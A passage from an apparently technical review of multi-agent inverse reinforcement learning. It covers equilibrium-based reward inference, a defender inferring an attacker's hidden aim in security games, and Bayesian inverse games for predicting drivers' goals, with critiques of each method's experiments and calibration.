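for all actions i and j. The first line means that neither player gains by deviating, and the second that neither loses if the other deviates. For a coordination equilibrium, the second line instead requires that no pair of actions would be better for either player.

A cooperative strategy requires only that no pair of actions has a higher total value, so the behaviour constrains only the sum r₁ + r₂. If two basketball players always pass to whoever has the better shot, the observer cannot tell which of them enjoys winning more, and must rely on the prior alone to divide the reward between them.

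Lin, Adams and Beling justify the 0/1 likelihood by saying that these solutions are unique whenever they exist. Their values are unique in the relevant sense, but the strategies need not be. If two drivers each get 1 for keeping to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, "both left" and "both right" are coordination equilibria, so the likelihood of each should depend on a rule for selecting between them.

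They give up the MAP estimate for the last two concepts, because they know of no linear conditions that make the observed play the equilibrium with the highest total. They use a linear program instead, which is also convex but has no prior distribution over rewards. It requires the observed play to be a correlated or Nash equilibrium, then maximises

Σ_s [V_π(s) − λ(y(s) − V_π(s))] + regularisation terms

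V_π(s) is the players' total value in state s, and y(s) is at least the highest total they could get by cooperating for one step and then returning to π. So the program favours rewards under which the players would gain little by cooperating more. Without the first V_π(s), the all-zero reward would be a perfect solution.

The justification is a theorem that, within one game, the best correlated equilibrium is the one closest to full cooperation by a related measure. But the program holds the equilibrium fixed and compares different games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so it is the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. An observer using the program would prefer payoffs under which mutual defection is also best for the pair, and so would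 fail to infer that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Grid games and soccer without the zero-sum assumption

Lin, Adams and Beling tested four of the concepts on two small grids where two players walk home. The players have separate homes in the first grid. In the second they share a home, and two barriers block half the attempts to pass. The observer knew the exact policies and the right solution concept. The table gives the errors in the inferred rewards for the first grid, with each set of rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

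| Players' solution concept | Matching method | Single-agent IRL | Decentralised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |

The matching methods won by similar margins on the second grid. Some of this success comes from the priors and the regularisation, which favoured sparse rewards that depend mainly on reaching home. Lin, Adams and Beling cite this strong prior information, the tuning of the regularisation and the exact policies as reasons for it.

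The method for utilitarian Nash equilibria was sensitive to missing data. In the first grid, which has 72 states, replacing the players' strategies in one randomly chosen state with uniformly random moves raised the error from 0 to 0.052. With ten such states the error was 0.116, more than the decentralised method's error with complete data.

They also tested the adversarial equilibrium on the soccer game. The players still followed a minimax bipolicy of a zero-sum game, but the observer assumed only an adversarial equilibrium and inferred each player's rewards separately. When the prior had the strong covariance and the medium or strong mean, a player using the inferred rewards did as well as an opponent who knew the true rewards. With the weak mean and strong covariance, it won 20.5% of rounds and lost 38.2% when every collision transferred the ball. It also lost more rounds than it won,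 at all three exchange rates, against a player whose rewards came from the zero-sum program with the same prior.

Lin, Adams and Beling conclude that weakening the assumption does little harm to the results, but their priors nearly guarantee this. The conditions for an adversarial equilibrium place the same limits on r₁ and −r₂ separately, so the program splits into two copies of the zero-sum program. All three prior means make one player's expected reward the negative of the other's. If the covariance matrices also match, both copies have the same solution, and the observer recovers a zero-sum game without having assumed one. A test in which the players' interests partly overlapped would show more about the method's abilities.

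### An opponent who hides its aim

In the models discussed so far, the players had no reason to care that someone was watching. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) makes the learner a defender in a zero-sum stochastic game against an attacker. The attacker's aim θ determines the rewards. In computer security, for example, the attacker may want to steal payment details or disrupt machinery. The defender knows only a prior over the possible aims, and neither player sees any rewards during play.

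After the attacker takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule changes the belief b about its aim to

b′(θ) = π_A(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ π_A(a | s, θ′) b(θ′)

The likelihood π_A is the attacker's strategy, which the attacker chooses knowing that the defender will try to learn from it. The attacker may therefore act against its immediate interest to keep its aim unclear.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thief and a guard who each choose, at the same time, between a museum and a gallery. The museum is worth θ to the thief and the gallery 1 − θ, but the thief gets only half as much if the guard chooses the same place. They play twice. An old record shows that θ was 1/3, but the thief's tastes have changed and θ is now 2/3. A guard who trusts the record goes to the gallery both times, and the thief collects 2/3 from the museum each time, or 4/3 in all.

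An adaptive guard tosses a coin in the first round. When the thief goes to the museum, the guard infers that θ is above one half and goes to the museum in the second. The thief gets 1/2 on average in the first round and 1/3 in the second, for a total of 5/6.

This thief does not hide its preference, though it would do better by hiding it. Going to the gallery first gives it only 1/4 on average, but the guard then goes to the gallery in the second round and leaves the museum, worth 2/3, unguarded. The thief's total is 11/12, more than the 5/6 it gets without hiding its preference, so the strategies in the example are not an equilibrium.

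Suppose θ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, and both rounds count equally. At equilibrium, the thief chooses the first target by tossing a coin, whatever its tastes. The guard then goes to that target with probability 7/8, and the thief collects 7/8 on average. The first move reveals nothing about θ, so the correct posterior equals the prior. A guard who assumed that the thief had gone to the target it preferred would be certain of the thief's tastes and wrong half the time.

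The guard's advantage over a guard who trusts the record also depends on the record being out of date. If the thief's tastes had not changed, always guarding the gallery would have limited the thief to 2/3.

A real defender does not know the attacker's strategy, so it cannot compute b′. Zhang and colleagues solve this with a second, "dual" game, in which the attacker also chooses its aim θ and receives a bonus ζ(θ) for that choice. The defender tracks these bonuses, one for each possible aim, instead of a belief. At each step it limits the largest total of bonus and expected loss over all aims, then updates the bonuses using only the attacker's action and the new state. With suitable starting bonuses, a defender that plays the dual game optimally also plays the original game optimally. Zhang and colleagues approximate both games by solving linear programs at selected beliefs and bonuses.

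The tests used random attack graphs with 6 to 10 nodes, 20 of each size. The attacker tries to move through a network by exploiting weaknesses, each with a success rate of 0.8, while the defender blocks some of them at each step. The baseline defender played an equilibrium strategy for an aim inferred from earlier attacks. Attackers collected less on average against the adaptive defender than against the baseline. As in the museum example, the baseline was at a disadvantage because the attacker's current aim generally differed from the earlier one.

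Because the game is zero-sum, its value is the same whichever equilibrium the players select. In the dual game, the defender also does not need to guess the attacker's strategy. But the defender has no posterior to test against the truth, and the experiments measured only the attacker's reward.

### Inferring another driver's goal

In traffic, the players' interests are only partly opposed, and equilibrium selection matters again. Two people who meet in a corridor can avoid a collision by both stepping to their left or both stepping to their right. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters and Tomlin (2020) treat the equilibrium as unknown. Their simulated robot inferred which equilibrium the people around it were aiming for and adopted the same one. This improved its predictions and lowered all players' costs.

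Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, infer a goal instead. A robot car approaches an intersection and meets a human driver who may turn left or go straight. Each driver plans 15 steps ahead to minimise

Σ_t ‖p_t − p_goal‖² + 0.1‖u_t‖² + 400 max(0, d_min − d_t)³

where p_t is the car's position, u_t its acceleration and steering, and d_t the distance between the cars. The robot knows this formula but not the other driver's p_goal. Computing a posterior directly would require solving a game for every candidate goal, several times a second.

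The method moves this work into training. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained with a variational objective like the one discussed earlier for a single agent:

1. The encoder turns 15 observed steps into a Gaussian distribution over z, a list of 16 numbers with no meaning of their own.
2. The decoder turns each z into a possible goal.
3. A game solver computes the drivers' equilibrium trajectories for that goal, and training adjusts both networks to make these match the observed ones.

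The decoder learns to output goals without labeled examples because the solver uses its output as a goal. To train the networks through the solver, the method calculates how the equilibrium would shift if the goal changed slightly. Training took 14 hours on 560 simulated encounters. After training, the robot needs only the two networks and can draw 1,000 samples from the posterior in about 7 milliseconds. The method also learns the prior from the data, and feeding random values of z to the decoder gives samples from it.

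Liu and colleagues compared several planners in 1,500 simulated encounters. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer to each other than they ever did with a robot that knew the true goal. The table covers encounters in which the other driver turned left.

| Robot's information about the goal | Human passes first | Robot passes first |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| MAP estimate | 0.78% | 2.24% |
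| Maximum likelihood, random start | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, start drawn from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| One draw from the learned prior, never updated | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Before the other driver starts to turn, almost any goal ahead of the car fits its movements, so maximum likelihood chooses among them almost arbitrarily. The prior rules out most of these goals. Most of the improvement in safety comes from combining this prior with the observations, since the MAP estimate is nearly as safe as the full posterior. The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 encounters, in which case 0.78% is a single collision. The learned prior was also unusually good, because the training and test goals came from the same distribution.

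The solver returns one equilibrium for each goal, so it determines which equilibrium the method assumes people will play. The simulated humans planned by solving the same kind of game, so they were unlikely to select equilibria differently. If a real driver yielded where the solver's equilibrium had both cars keep moving, the method might infer the wrong goal.

If a posterior is calibrated, its 90% regions contain the true value 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues did not test this. They did check the inference separately in a highway simulation, where one car follows another and the observer infers the rear driver's preferred speed. The learned prior closely matched the true one, which had peaks at 6 and 14 metres per second. The posterior was narrow when the rear driver could travel at the preferred speed and wide when the car in front was in the way. The posterior should behave this way,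 but a few plotted examples cannot show whether its widths are correct.

### Adding camera images

*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a camera image to the observed movements. A pretrained vision network reduces the image to 768 numbers, which the encoder combines with the trajectory. A second decoder reconstructs these numbers from z. The method can therefore learn how a certain type of vehicle tends to behave, without a hand-written model of how goals affect images. Sampling still takes about 7 milliseconds.

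The baseline was the same method without images. Each version drove in 500 encounters in a realistic driving simulator. In the first test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. When the other car turned left and passed first, the collision rate was 0.0% with images and 1.57% without. The robot that used images also steered less when the other car went straight, because it did not have to prepare for a turn.

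In the second test, the images gave a weaker clue to whether the other vehicle would turn left. One vehicle in five was a truck, which could not turn left, and the rest were cars, half of which did. When a car turned left, there was one collision in 173 encounters with images (0.58%) and three in 173 without (1.73%), a difference that could easily be chance. Seeing a car should not help much anyway, since it only raises the probability of a left turn from 40% to 50%. The clearer benefit was again smoother driving, this time when the other vehicle was a truck.

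Jain and colleagues keep the solver and its implicit rule for selecting an equilibrium. They compare the posteriors with the true goals in examples, but do not report how often the posterior regions contain those goals.

### Closed-form updates during play

Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, avoid the long training by making the inference linear. A differential game takes place in continuous time. Each player i controls an input u_i, such as the force on a shared tool, and tries to minimise the total of a state cost Q_i(x) and an input cost u_iᵀR_i u_i. At a Nash equilibrium in which the inputs depend only on the current state x, these costs satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

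0 = Q_i(x) + u_iᵀR_i u_i + ∇V_i(x)ᵀẋ

V_i is player i's remaining cost, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. In this continuous-time counterpart of Bellman's equation, the cost a player incurs at each moment equals the rate at which its remaining cost falls.

The observer sees x, ẋ and both players' inputs. If Q_i and V_i are weighted sums of known features, the equation and the optimality condition for each player's input are both linear in the unknown weights W. Together they give a regression, y = ΦW + noise, where the observations determine y and Φ. The observer fixes one entry of R_i to set the scale of the costs, because multiplying them all by a positive constant wouldn't change the players' optimal inputs.

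With a Gaussian prior with mean m and covariance S, and Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, each new observation changes the posterior by

K = SΦᵀ(ΦSΦᵀ + Σ)⁻¹

m_new = m + K(y − Φm)

S_new = (I − KΦ)S

The posterior stays Gaussian, and the observer can discard each observation after using it.

This approach needs no rule for selecting an equilibrium during inference, because the equation holds at whichever equilibrium the players have reached. Like the zero-sum program, it takes the players' behaviour as given and never solves the game. Its use for prediction is limited, however, because the inferred V_1 assumes that player 2 keeps its current policy. If player 2 changes policy, player 1's best response may change too, and predicting it would require solving a new game and possibly choosing among its equilibria.

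The first test used a game with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and four state variables. The estimates of player 1's costs quickly approached the true values, and after only 30 observations the mean prediction closely followed player 1's actual inputs. Bianchin and colleagues also drew 10,000 trajectories from the posterior and built an envelope around them. With 99% confidence, another trajectory drawn from the posterior leaves the envelope with probability at most 5.31%. This guarantee applies only to trajectories drawn from the posterior. If the posterior over a player's costs is inaccurate, the player's actual trajectories could leave the envelope far more often.

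In the second test, a human and a robot shared control of a nonlinear system with one state variable. After 500 updates, or five seconds, the estimated value functions were close to the true ones in the states the players had visited, and uncertainty remained larger elsewhere. Neither test compared the method with another or checked its calibration over repeated runs.

Calibration is a particular concern here because the updates treat errors at successive moments as independent. Suppose a weight has a prior variance of 1, and each of 100 observations measures it directly with a noise variance of 1. The posterior variance is then 1/101, or about 0.01. But if the observations come a hundredth of a second apart and the features misdescribe the player's costs in the same way throughout that second, all 100 may share a single error. The posterior variance should then be 0.5, so an observer who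 computed 0.01 would be far too confident.
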